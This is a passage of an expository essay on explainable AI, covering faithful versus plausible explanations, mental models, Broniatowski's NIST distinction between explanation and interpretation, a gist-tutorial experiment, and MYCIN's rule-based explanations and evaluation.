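# What makes explanations of AI outputs understandable: mental models and human expertise

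## What it means to understand an AI system's output

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The name comes from a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran in the late 2010s, but the need is older. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice. In the broad sense, an explanation is any account of an output given to a person, and researchers disagree about what it has to get right. Some hold that it must describe how the system actually produced the output, while others would accept an account that lets people predict the system or act sensibly on its output.

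### One rejection, three accounts

A letting agency might screen tenants with a small statistical model called a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about an applicant and turns the total into a probability that the tenancy will go well. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such a case without figures; the figures below are invented. In this example, the agency rejects anyone who scores below 50%. One applicant earns three times the rent, has never rented before and paid one bill late in the past year. The table compares her with a typical tenant whom the agency accepted.

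| Input | Weight | Applicant | Points | Typical tenant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −3.0 | | −3.0 |
| Income divided by rent | 0.8 | 3 | +2.4 | 3 | +2.4 |
| Years of rental history | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +2.4 |
| Late bills in the past year | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (z) | | | −1.5 | | +1.8 |
| Probability, 1/(1 + e^−z) | | | 18% | | 86% |

The arithmetic is one complete explanation of the rejection. Anyone who repeats the sum gets −1.5 and then 18%. But most applicants would not understand the decision any better after reading it.

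A shorter account gives her lack of rental history as the main reason. Her own column does not show this, because rental history adds zero to her total. It is the main reason only when she is compared with the typical tenant, who gains 2.4 points from four years of renting. Her late bill lowers her total by 0.9 points, and her income makes no difference.

The agency could also tell her what to do next. Three years of renting elsewhere would raise her score to 57%, but someone whom agencies keep rejecting cannot easily build up a rental history. Alternatively, she would score 52% today if she applied for a flat that cost a fifth of her income. That advice follows directly from the weights, but she could not infer it from the main reason.

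All three accounts are true of the model, but they differ in how much of the calculation they describe and in what the applicant can do with them. Whether an explanation has to describe the process matters a great deal when nobody can read that process, but it hardly matters here, because the formula is small enough for the agency to print in full.

### Why nobody can read a large model as a list of rules

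A computer found the weights 0.8, 0.6 and −0.9 by adjusting them until the formula's probabilities fitted the records of past tenancies as closely as possible. Weights are "learned" when people choose the general form of the formula and a computer fits the numbers to data.

A neural network is also a learned formula. It consists of many small sums like the one in the table, arranged in layers. Each total goes through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero, and the results become the inputs of the next layer. Large networks contain billions of weights. Their owners can look up every weight, but a single one rarely represents anything with a name, such as rental history, and its effect on a given case depends on many others. A full list of the operations would be exact, but no human could use it, and researchers have no general method for reducing it to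 a short list of if-then rules with the same outputs.

Engineers call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens between them. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, cite two causes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin: the owner may keep the system secret, or the system may be too complex for any human to understand. They add that understanding comes in degrees and depends on the person. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, make the same point about regressions, which many researchers treat as inherently understandable. Doctors with the right training can follow a regression with a handful of inputs, but many of their patients cannot. A regression with 1,000 inputs and hundreds of interaction terms might well be too complex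 for anyone to follow.

### Mental models

A person who understands a system has what psychologists call a mental model of it, an internal working picture that she uses to predict and explain what the system does.

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions on it first. A person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about the world. An engineer can thus work out whether a bridge will bear a train before building it. The model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls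 with the tide. He also warned that any such model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object.

Philip Johnson-Laird, author of *Mental Models* (1983), held that understanding a thing consists in having a "working model" of it in the mind. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *The Nature of Explanation*, he wrote that an explanation gives the listener a blueprint for building such a model, and that a blueprint that satisfies one person may be grossly inadequate for another. His own theory dealt mostly with the temporary models people form while solving logic problems, as Gentner points out in *Mental Models, Psychology of* (2002). Work on AI explanations usually uses "mental model" in the wider sense of a person's lasting knowledge of how something behaves.

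That wider sense owes much to Donald Norman, who watched people use pocket calculators. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), he concluded that mental models have to work but need not be technically accurate, and usually are not. His users pressed the clear key several times before every problem, even on calculators that didn't need clearing. The habit took almost no effort and let them follow one rule on every calculator they owned.

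Other wrong mental models do more harm. Gentner describes householders who think a thermostat works like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting heats the house faster. Most furnaces run at a constant rate, and these families wasted fuel by repeatedly adjusting the dial. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought high coolant pressure meant there was too much coolant, so they pumped large amounts out. The coolant level was actually dangerously low, and the water was turning to steam.

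A mental model has to do more than predict ordinary cases. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write that a good one helps a user interpret and predict a system, mentally simulate it, and know its limits. For example, a letting agent who knows that the formula has no input for savings, or for a parent willing to guarantee the rent, also knows when to overrule it. Much of the field assumes that good explanations improve the mental model, and that a better mental model leads to well-placed trust and better work. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) set out this reasoning in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, but they call it a hypothesis, and any step in it can fail even if the others hold.

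### Faithful, plausible, simulatable, post hoc

Suppose the agency tells the applicant that it rejected her for unstable employment. She believes it because she has changed jobs twice in a year, but the formula has no input for employment. The explanation is *plausible* (it convinces people) but not *faithful* (it does not correctly reflect what drove the output). Conversely, "One late phone bill lowered your score by 0.9 points" is faithful, but she may find it absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats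 the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a person who could already see how the model worked would not need one. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as removing or changing the input that an explanation names and checking whether the output changes. This is easy with the agency's formula. Giving the applicant four years of rental history raises her result from 18% to 71%, so rental history did matter. For language models, the tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure faithfulness in degrees, because any explanation shorter than the process leaves something out, as "no rental history"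 leaves out the late bill.

*Simulatability* is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the system's output on other inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal with separating two ways to test it. In forward simulation a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation she sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts what happens after a change. (An older use of the word, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), concerns the model itself: a person can take in the whole of it and work it through, as with the table above.)

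The rental case shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose we give the applicant two years of rental history and ask people what the model will decide. Those who were told "no rental history" will probably expect her to pass, while those who were told "unstable employment" will expect no change. The formula gives 43%, which is still a rejection, so the people with the false explanation are right. With three years of history she passes, and the other group is right instead.

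A *post hoc* explanation is one that a separate method or model produces after the output. If a vendor sold the agency its model but kept the formula secret, a second program could submit altered copies of the application and record how the probability changes. Suppose it changes each input by one unit. The applicant's probability would be 29% with one more year of rental history and 35% with one fewer late bill, so the program would name the late bill as the main reason. If it instead replaced each input with the typical tenant's value, it would name rental history, and neither report would be false. Martens and colleagues warn that a single prediction can have several distinct explanations of this sort, and that the approximate version of SHAP, a popular method for scoring inputs, can pick different "important" inputs on two runs. Other post hoc methods are less closely tied to the model.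 A program trained on human agents' rejection letters would probably write convincing ones, but nothing would guarantee that they described the formula at all.

### Three positions

Rudin is the best-known defender of the view that an explanation must report the real process. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, she argues that designers should build interpretable models from the start, because post hoc explanations of a black box are less faithful. American credit law sets a similar standard. Regulation B, which Broniatowski quotes, requires lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", so a lender who sent the employment letter would breach it. Jacovi and Goldberg share Rudin's concern, but they regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing and call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". If they are right, anyone who requires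 explanations to report the real process must either keep the largest models out of some decisions or say how much approximation is acceptable.

A second camp asks only that people be able to predict the system. Mueller and colleagues write that a successful explanation should let the user foresee what the system will do, including where it will go wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* finds the same standard in the DARPA programme and in work by Kim, Lage, and Hase and Bansal. Its great advantage is that researchers can measure it without examining the model's internals. Its weakness, as the employment letter shows, is that people can predict correctly from a false story on the cases someone happens to test. How serious this is depends on the range of cases tested. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a view on which simulatability is a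 special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model making the predictions. This view has some merit, because the employment story will fail if the applications are varied widely enough.

Broniatowski comes closest to the view that an explanation only needs to let people decide well. He writes that a system meant to convey an output's meaning should provide no more detail than a consequential decision requires. Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose work Merry and colleagues discuss, similarly ask whether people do a task better with the explanation than without it. By this standard, the advice about a cheaper flat is a better explanation than the full table.

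An explanation can help users make better decisions without teaching them anything true about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. A more practical difficulty is that different people have different decisions to make. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected borrower who is told that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have won approval. This is true and she can plan around it, but the lender has not told her that a simpler change, listing her as a man, would also have worked. A regulator and the developer who has to fix the model both need to know that. This is one reason Broniatowski keeps a place for mechanistic explanations, which describe the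 process that produced the output.

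## The NIST proposal to separate explanation from interpretation

By 2021 lawmakers and engineers were asking for "explanations" of AI outputs without agreeing on what the word meant. The EU's data protection regulation mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision", and computer scientists had offered several rival definitions. In one, an explanation is good once people "can no longer keep asking why". Broniatowski argued in his report for NIST that people were using the word for two things. He reserves "explanation" for the mechanistic kind and calls the other an *interpretation*, which gives the meaning of an output to someone who has to act on it.

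His simplest example is a car's "check engine" light. The mechanistic explanation is that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The driver can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about fuel, but the mechanic could not use it to repair the car.

Broniatowski thinks developers mostly need mechanistic explanations and users mostly need interpretations. If a program refuses too many visa applications because its training data were unbalanced, a developer who learns this can collect better data and retrain it. An applicant can't use that information. She wants to know the standards for getting a visa and whether she meets them, and her lawyer wants to know the legal implications. Developers who know nothing about immigration, meanwhile, may follow every step of the calculation and still not see what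 an error would mean for an applicant.

He also judges the two kinds of account by different standards. A mechanistic explanation has to match the implementation, while an interpretation has to make sense in light of the system's purpose. Suppose a program sorts job applicants by merit and marks one of them "not eligible". A developer would explain the mechanism by pointing to the borderline candidates in the training data with whom the algorithm compared her. The employer has to judge the result by asking whether the program really sorts by merit. If it sorted by age, it would fail that test even if the developer described its arithmetic exactly.

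The division between explanation and interpretation is not always sharp. Broniatowski borrows a scheme from Jens Rasmussen, who studied how engineers cope with complex systems such as nuclear power plants. Applied to a loan system, it has five levels, from top to bottom: the purpose of recommending loans, the credit score, the neural network that produces the score, the computation, and the physical machines. Moving down a level answers a "how" question, and moving up answers a "why" question. The credit score is part of the "how" for a loan officer who wonders where a recommendation came from, but part of the "why" for an engineer who wonders what the network is for. Broniatowski accepts that for some developers explanation and interpretation may be almost the same.

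### Gist and verbatim

Broniatowski argues that an interpretation is not a mechanistic explanation with the details left out. He bases this on fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of memory and decision making that the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed.

Suppose a forecast puts the chance of rain at the beach at 6.1342%. According to the theory's proponents, a reader stores both the number itself, which they call the *verbatim* representation, and a *gist*, the bottom-line meaning, which might be "essentially no chance of rain". They hold that she forms both at the same time, using what she already knows about weather and beaches to form the gist rather than deriving it from the stored number. If they are right, adding decimal places to the forecast will not improve her gist, and a full description of the forecaster's equations may not improve it either.

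People form several gists of the same information, some more precise than others. The simplest gists are categories, most basically "some" and "none". A more precise gist ranks things as "more" or "less". When people decide, they prefer the least precise representation that still separates their options. Someone choosing between two beaches needs only the categories if one has some chance of rain and the other has essentially none. If both have some chance, she has to compare which has less. If the drier beach is also further away, each beach is better in one respect, so ranking them isn't enough and she may need the exact numbers.

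She can't use a category to decide what to do until she attaches a value to it. She knows from experience that a dry day at the beach is fun and a wet one isn't. Broniatowski holds that people keep such values in long-term memory and that machine-learning systems cannot simply extract them from data.

According to the theory, experts rely less on exact figures than novices do, at least within their own field. Broniatowski's examples include NASA engineers who sort options into "costly" and "costless" when they decide about launching cargo missions. Novices tend to apply rules by rote, whereas experts have learned which details they can ignore. Experts do still look at details sometimes. A meteorologist who also understands the forecasting model might recognise the signs of a cold front in its coefficients, conclude that rain is a real possibility and stay away from the beach despite the 6%.

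The theory thus gives intuition a more positive role than does the "heuristics and biases" research that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began, which associates intuition with poor decisions. It also allows for differences between people, since those who are good with numbers or enjoy mental effort are more willing to work with precise representations. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability can suit everyone, and that designers should learn about the skills and habits of a system's users.

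Broniatowski is not a neutral judge of the theory, since he published a formal version of it with Reyna in 2018. He reports that it predicts people's choices better than cumulative prospect theory, its main rival in the heuristics tradition. Most of the evidence he reviews concerns memory, reading and medical decisions, and he had little evidence about AI outputs in 2021. He cites an experiment in which people who saw a model with only a few inputs predicted no more accurately than others. They may have been worse at correcting the model's mistakes, because they had too much information to take in.

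### Whether to prescribe an antibiotic

Broniatowski's medical example is an imaginary system that advises doctors whether to prescribe antibiotics for nose and throat infections. It is a logistic regression, like the letting agency's formula, and its inputs include fever, cough, a runny nose, swollen lymph nodes and pus on the tonsils. For one patient, it gives a 5–10% probability of a bacterial illness, and the recommendation is to prescribe nothing and do no further tests.

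A mechanistic explanation would list the coefficients and the patient's symptoms, and show that multiplying them and adding up the results gives 5–10%. An interpretation would tell the doctor that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, that they could have uncomfortable side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by promoting resistance. Each of these statements connects a simple category with something the doctor cares about. Unlike the calculation, they give her a reason not to prescribe antibiotics.

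But this interpretation does not follow from the probability alone. Out of 100 such patients, between five and ten would have a bacterial illness. Broniatowski's imaginary system describes the chance that antibiotics would help as "virtually nil", but "small but real" would be just as fair. He acknowledges that an expert might prescribe them anyway, because the patient is especially prone to bacterial infections or because "it's better to be safe than sorry". That doctor would be interpreting the chance as "some", while the system's designers interpreted it as "none".

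So whoever writes the interpretation makes a good part of the decision. A doctor who sees the figure can choose her own category, but if she sees only "virtually nil", someone else has already chosen it. Broniatowski proposes that designers elicit the relevant values from users, which helps when the users agree. A frail patient and a public health agency worried about resistance probably do not, and he offers no procedure for deciding between them.

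The example also shows why he is dissatisfied with the usual tools of explainable AI. SHAP might report that the absence of fever lowered the probability by a certain amount. A data scientist could use this to look for faults, but the doctor would have one more number to interpret. Broniatowski argues that charting the scores would not be enough without base rates, thresholds and other marks that show where one meaningful category ends and the next begins.

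### Coherence, correspondence and grey-box models

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for judging a conclusion. A conclusion meets the standard of *coherence* if it follows from accepted premises by sound rules. It meets the standard of *correspondence* if it matches the facts, no matter how anyone reached it. A geometry teacher marking a proof uses coherence, while a gambler checking a race result uses correspondence.

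In AI, Broniatowski associates coherence with *white-box models*, whose rules people can read and follow, such as linear models and rule-based expert systems like MYCIN. If the rules are right and the program applies them without error, its conclusions must be right too. If a rule is wrong or lacks an exception that any doctor would know, the program will still apply it, but people can trace the conclusion back to that rule. He associates correspondence with *black-box models*, especially deep neural networks, which people can judge only by their results. Such a model may predict well for a bad reason, such as an accidental pattern in its training data, in which case nobody can be confident that it will keep predicting well.

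This mapping is rough because whether people can read a model is separate from why its designers accept it. The letting agency's formula, a fitted linear model, is white-box because anyone can read it. But no rule of sound reasoning produced its weights. A computer chose them to fit past tenancies, which is a correspondence standard.

Hammond thought science seeks both coherence and correspondence but achieves both "only in advanced, successful work". Until then, most disciplines must work with contradictory facts and competing theories. This is harder for policymakers than for researchers, because people expect policymakers to act. Broniatowski sees the same problem in AI, where the law may require reasons for a particular decision but engineers can show only that the system is accurate on average.

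Human experts, likewise, can be right about the world while breaking the rules of probability. Broniatowski cites Adam and Reyna's 2005 study of how experts estimate the risks of sexually transmitted infections for this finding. In a hypothetical case, a doctor might put a patient's risk of chlamydia at 10% and her risk of any sexually transmitted infection at 8%. These estimates lack coherence because chlamydia is one of those infections, so its risk cannot exceed the overall risk. But the doctor may still be right to test this patient and not the next one, in which case the judgment succeeds by correspondence.

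Her reasons may not be consistent from case to case either. Broniatowski compares an expert's explanation to a straight line that approximates a short stretch of a curve, since it fits the case at hand but may fail elsewhere. Much expert knowledge is also tacit, meaning that experts use it but cannot put it into words. Still, when colleagues question an expert about a decision, she can usually say what she was trying to achieve. In one study he cites, expert tennis players tended to justify their actions by the goals of the game, while novices focused on the mechanics of particular strokes.

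From this he derives a "third way", the *grey-box model*. It would give users a rationale that uses simple categories to connect the decision with the system's purpose and their own values. Users would not get the full account of the mechanism that a white box provides, but they would not have to trust the model blindly, as they would a black box. The antibiotic advice is the kind of output he has in mind.

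Grey-box design in this sense is a goal, and Broniatowski argues for it by analogy with human experts. He does not give an algorithm, a training method or a test that would show whether a given system qualifies. He also leaves open whether a computer could match outputs with suitable gists on its own or whether experts in the field would have to curate them. (Researchers have since used the idea of a partly readable model in other ways, and some working medical systems, for pneumonia and for knee X-rays, have doctors' concepts in the model itself.)

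The analogy has a weak point. People trust an expert's rationale partly because they can ask follow-up questions and partly because they assume that her reasons influenced her decision. A tennis player who says she was trying to draw her opponent to the net was probably doing that. But a program that attaches sentences about side effects and resistance to every recommendation against antibiotics has not weighed either one. In Broniatowski's example, the regression estimates only how likely a bacterial illness is. The designers weighed the side effects and resistance, and they would have to answer the doctor's questions.

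### An experiment with three web links

The most direct test of the proposal is Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*. They used Information Tracer, an online tool that shows how a web link has spread on social media. It is meant to help people recognise coordinated misinformation campaigns, in which a small group makes an article look more popular than it is.

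The tool displays three main metrics. The "breakout scale" measures how many social media platforms the link has spread to. The other two are the average number of tweets per user who shared the link and the percentage of tweets that came from the most active 10% of users. Average values appear next to each metric for comparison.

In July 2021 the researchers recruited crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After they excluded those who failed attention checks or skipped the tutorial, 205 remained. Each participant examined one of three links, each leading to an article containing misinformation about COVID-19, and judged whether a coordinated campaign was spreading the article. One link was above average on all three metrics, another was at or below average on all three, and the third, which was ambiguous, was far above average on only one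 metric.

Everyone received a tutorial on how the tool calculates its metrics. For example, it taught that an article has a breakout score of 2 if people shared it widely on Twitter and Facebook and posted it once on Reddit without any comments. About half of the participants, chosen at random, then received a second tutorial, "The Bottom Line". It explained that a high breakout score might indicate a campaign, because an article on more platforms can reach and manipulate more people. It added that most links score 1 or lower. It also explained that if the top 10% of users wrote 18% of the tweets for a link, that was about average, but 33% might be a warning sign.

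Participants rated their link on eight statements, such as "This URL shows evidence of coordinated posting". The researchers averaged the answers into one score from −3 to +3 and compared the six groups, one for each combination of link and tutorial. The table gives their three main results.

| Effect on the rating | F | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which link people saw | F(2,199) = 31.05 | < 0.001 | 0.24 |
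| Whether they had the gist tutorial | F(1,199) = 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Interaction of link and tutorial | F(2,199) = 3.74 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The middle row shows no main effect, so the gist tutorial did not detectably raise or lower ratings on average. This is a good result, because the tutorial could easily have made people suspicious of everything. The interaction matters more, because it shows that the tutorial's effect depended on the link. People who had read the tutorial rated the clearly coordinated link higher and the clearly uncoordinated one lower, so they told the two apart better. The p-value means that if the tutorial made no difference, chance would produce an interaction at least this large about 3% of the time.

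The effect was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.04. The interaction therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other two effects don't explain. It remained when the researchers controlled for participants' numeracy, cognitive reflection and work experience. It also remained when they controlled for whether participants had read the metrics on the screen correctly, so the effect does not seem to come from reading the numbers more accurately.

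The ambiguous link is harder to assess. People with the gist tutorial were more likely than the others to attribute it to a campaign, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the clearly coordinated link. Gleaves and Broniatowski consider this consistent with fuzzy-trace theory, since people who think in terms of "some" and "none" would put a possible campaign and a definite one in the same category. That may well be right, but the gist tutorial may then hide a difference that matters. Treating the two links alike does little harm when a moderator is choosing articles for a closer look, but a moderator who is about to delete them might remove an article because of a single unusual number.

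The design is also limited because the gist group had more to read, and the researchers could not measure how long anyone spent reading. The gist group may therefore have done better simply because it spent more time on the material. The researchers point out that fatigue cannot explain why the other group did worse, because the gist group also read the first tutorial.

A bigger problem, in my reading of the tutorials, would be impossible to fix with a stopwatch.

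The first tutorial gave no guidance on how to judge a link, so only the gist group learned that high numbers were a warning sign. To isolate the effect of gist, researchers would have to give the other group a rule without the reason for it, such as "answer yes if the breakout score is above 1", and test whether people who also knew the reason did better.

The experiment also took its "right" answers from the tool's own metrics, because it is often hard to establish who is behind a link. It therefore showed that the gist tutorial helped people read the metrics as the tool's designers intended, but it did not test what Hammond calls correspondence. If the metrics were misleading, the tutorial would have made people more confident in wrong answers.

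Even so, the result supports part of Broniatowski's case. The gist tutorial added almost nothing about how the tool calculates its metrics, yet people used the tool better after reading it. Gleaves and Broniatowski add that the metrics were not very helpful to people who did not know what they meant. Participants who said they could make sense of the output also told the links apart better, whichever tutorial they had read. These tended to be people with more mathematical ability or more confidence in their ability. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski had earlier run a pilot with 43 users of prototype machine-learning systems, reported in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). They found that making sense of results and being able to explain how a system produced them were statistically distinct, with a correlation of 0.33.

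Neither study offers much evidence for or against the claim about experts. Crowdworkers who reported more experience in data science scored lower on numeracy, though they rated their own mathematical ability higher. Gleaves and Broniatowski suggest repeating the experiment with computer scientists or with journalists who cover misinformation.

### What NIST did with the distinction

NIST was working on a second report at the same time, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312). It released a draft in August 2020 and, according to NIST's *AI Research* (2020), the final version in September 2021, five months after Broniatowski's report. ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* reproduces the draft's four principles. A system should supply evidence or reasons for all its outputs. Its explanations should be "meaningful", so that individual users can understand them. They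 should also have "explanation accuracy", meaning that they correctly reflect the process that generated the output. The system should operate only under the conditions its designers built it for, or when it has enough confidence in its output.

"Explanation accuracy" is essentially faithfulness, and "meaningful" is close to what Broniatowski wants from an interpretation. He would also accept that different groups of users may need different explanations, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Can AI Explain Itself?*. But under the draft, a single explanation should have both qualities, whereas Broniatowski assigns them to two separate accounts. He would be satisfied with an interpretation that helped the doctor decide but left out the regression. That interpretation would meet the draft's accuracy principle only if whatever it said about the process was also correct.

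NIST adopted his vocabulary in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose. According to NIST, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made the decision and what that means to the user.

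NIST advises organisations to describe why a system made a particular prediction, but the word "why" brings back some of the confusion that Broniatowski wanted to remove. If a rejected tenant asks why the agency turned her down, "because you have no rental history" is a claim about what drove the output, and someone can check it against the formula. "Because we want tenants who pay on time" gives the system's purpose and would be equally true of every other rejection. NIST does not specify which of these answers would be enough.

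NIST is now revising the framework. According to a note added later to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Explainability is not on that list. By early December 2026 NIST had not released a revised version, so the 2023 definitions still stood. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated in September 2026, still lists the framework and a plan for a version tailored to critical infrastructure.

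Outside NIST, many computer scientists use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Rudin does separate them, but she calls a model interpretable when its form is simple or respects knowledge of the field, and explainable when a second, post hoc model accounts for it. She would call the letting agency's formula an interpretable model, whereas Broniatowski would say that an agency that prints the formula has given the applicant an explanation but not yet an interpretation. NIST itself slips back into the common usage when it warns of a trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy, in the same chapter that defines interpretability as the meaning of an output. The warning makes sense if "interpretable" means "simple enough to follow", but there is no obvious reason why a more accurate output should mean less to its user.

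### When the bottom line is wrong

An interpretation can make perfect sense and still be wrong about the system, which is a more serious problem than a clash of terms that careful definitions can fix. Suppose a fault in the clinic's software records every patient's temperature as normal. A patient comes in with a temperature of 39.5°C and badly swollen tonsils. Because the calculation leaves out the fever, the model gives her a 5–10% chance of a bacterial illness, which is too low. The doctor reads that antibiotics are almost certain not to help, may have side effects and could harm others. These statements are just as convincing as if the model had worked properly, because they are the same ones she would have read then. The error is visible in the entry "fever: no" in the list of coefficients and symptoms, which the doctor would find tedious to read.

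Broniatowski would probably reply that finding such faults is the developers' job. He observes that users will often assume that developers implemented an algorithm correctly and trained it on representative data. This division of labour is reasonable, and people rely on it whenever they take a prescribed drug without knowing how it works. But it means that an interpretation is only as reliable as someone else's checks, and in this case the doctor was best placed to notice the mistake.

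A better interpretation would include the part of the mechanism that the doctor can check. "A bacterial illness is unlikely because the patient has no fever" is short, uses terms that every doctor knows, and would have exposed the fault at once. Broniatowski's rental example has this quality, since the lack of a rental history is a meaningful reason and actually affects the score. Designers can write such sentences for a logistic regression because they can see what each input contributes. For a deep neural network, they would need a post hoc method to find the reason, and the doctor would have to trust that method as well.

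## MYCIN and the expert systems that explained their reasoning

A program that runs on written rules can print the rules it used, so it needs no post hoc method to find the reasons for its output. The best-known example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that applies specialists' knowledge of a narrow field, and a clear case of what Hammond called coherence. It first covered bacterial infections of the blood and later meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work with uncertain and missing information.

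### One rule at work

MYCIN's rules came from infectious disease specialists. Programmers helped the specialists turn their clinical judgments into if-then statements, and called this work "knowledge engineering". For the meningitis rules, the team also drew on published case series and on hundreds of patient records from three hospitals, as Yu, Fagan and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

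Each conclusion carried a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (known to be false) to +1 (known to be true), with 0 for no opinion either way. Under Rule 009, for example, a round bacterium that tests negative on the Gram stain, a laboratory dye, is *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the team built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions. Each function had a template the program used to translate it into English, so the team didn't have to write a separate explanation for each new rule. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they were translations of the same rules the program ran.

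The program reasoned by *backward chaining*. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and looked up every rule that could help reach it. Any condition in those rules that it could not yet confirm became a new goal. This continued until it reached facts that only the doctor could supply. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the goal of identifying the organism led to Rule 003, which requires the organism's family. Rule 037 can supply the family, but one of its conditions is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. No rule could confirm that condition, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer.

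The table shows step by step how Rule 037 applies, assuming the doctor is sure of her answers and the patient fell ill at home.

| Condition in Rule 037 | Certainty |
|---|---|
| The organism is Gram-negative | 1.0 |
| It is rod-shaped | 1.0 |
| It can grow with or without oxygen | 0.8 |
| The patient did not catch it in hospital | 1.0 |
| Weakest condition | 0.8 |
| Strength of the rule | 0.8 |
| Certainty that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

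The Enterobacteriaceae are a family of mostly gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. A second rule that supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5 would close half the remaining distance to full certainty, raising the total from 0.64 to 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

### WHY and HOW

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. When she did this after a question about hospital infection, MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's family. It listed the three conditions of Rule 037 that it had already established and the one still open, then gave the rule's conclusion and its certainty. When she typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up to the next goal, explaining that it needed the family to identify the organism, and printed Rule 003.

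The HOW command worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to its source. When a user asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027, which had given that conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8 and the alternative, an organism that grows only without oxygen, 0.2. When the user asked how it had established that the organism was Gram-negative, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the user had answered.

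To answer such requests, MYCIN kept a record of the consultation as a tree. Each goal had a node that listed the questions the program had asked and the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. The program moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. A doctor could also ask why the program had *not* reached some conclusion, and it would use the same record to report what had blocked the relevant rules.

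### Good prescriptions and the wish for reasons

Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice in a study first published in 1979. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed for all ten from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

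| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (80 per prescriber) | Cases accepted by most raters (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (mean of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 acceptable ratings, two more than the best-rated faculty member. The researchers' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), but this does not establish that MYCIN beat the specialists. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four raters would have done the same, but the other four marked it unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well.

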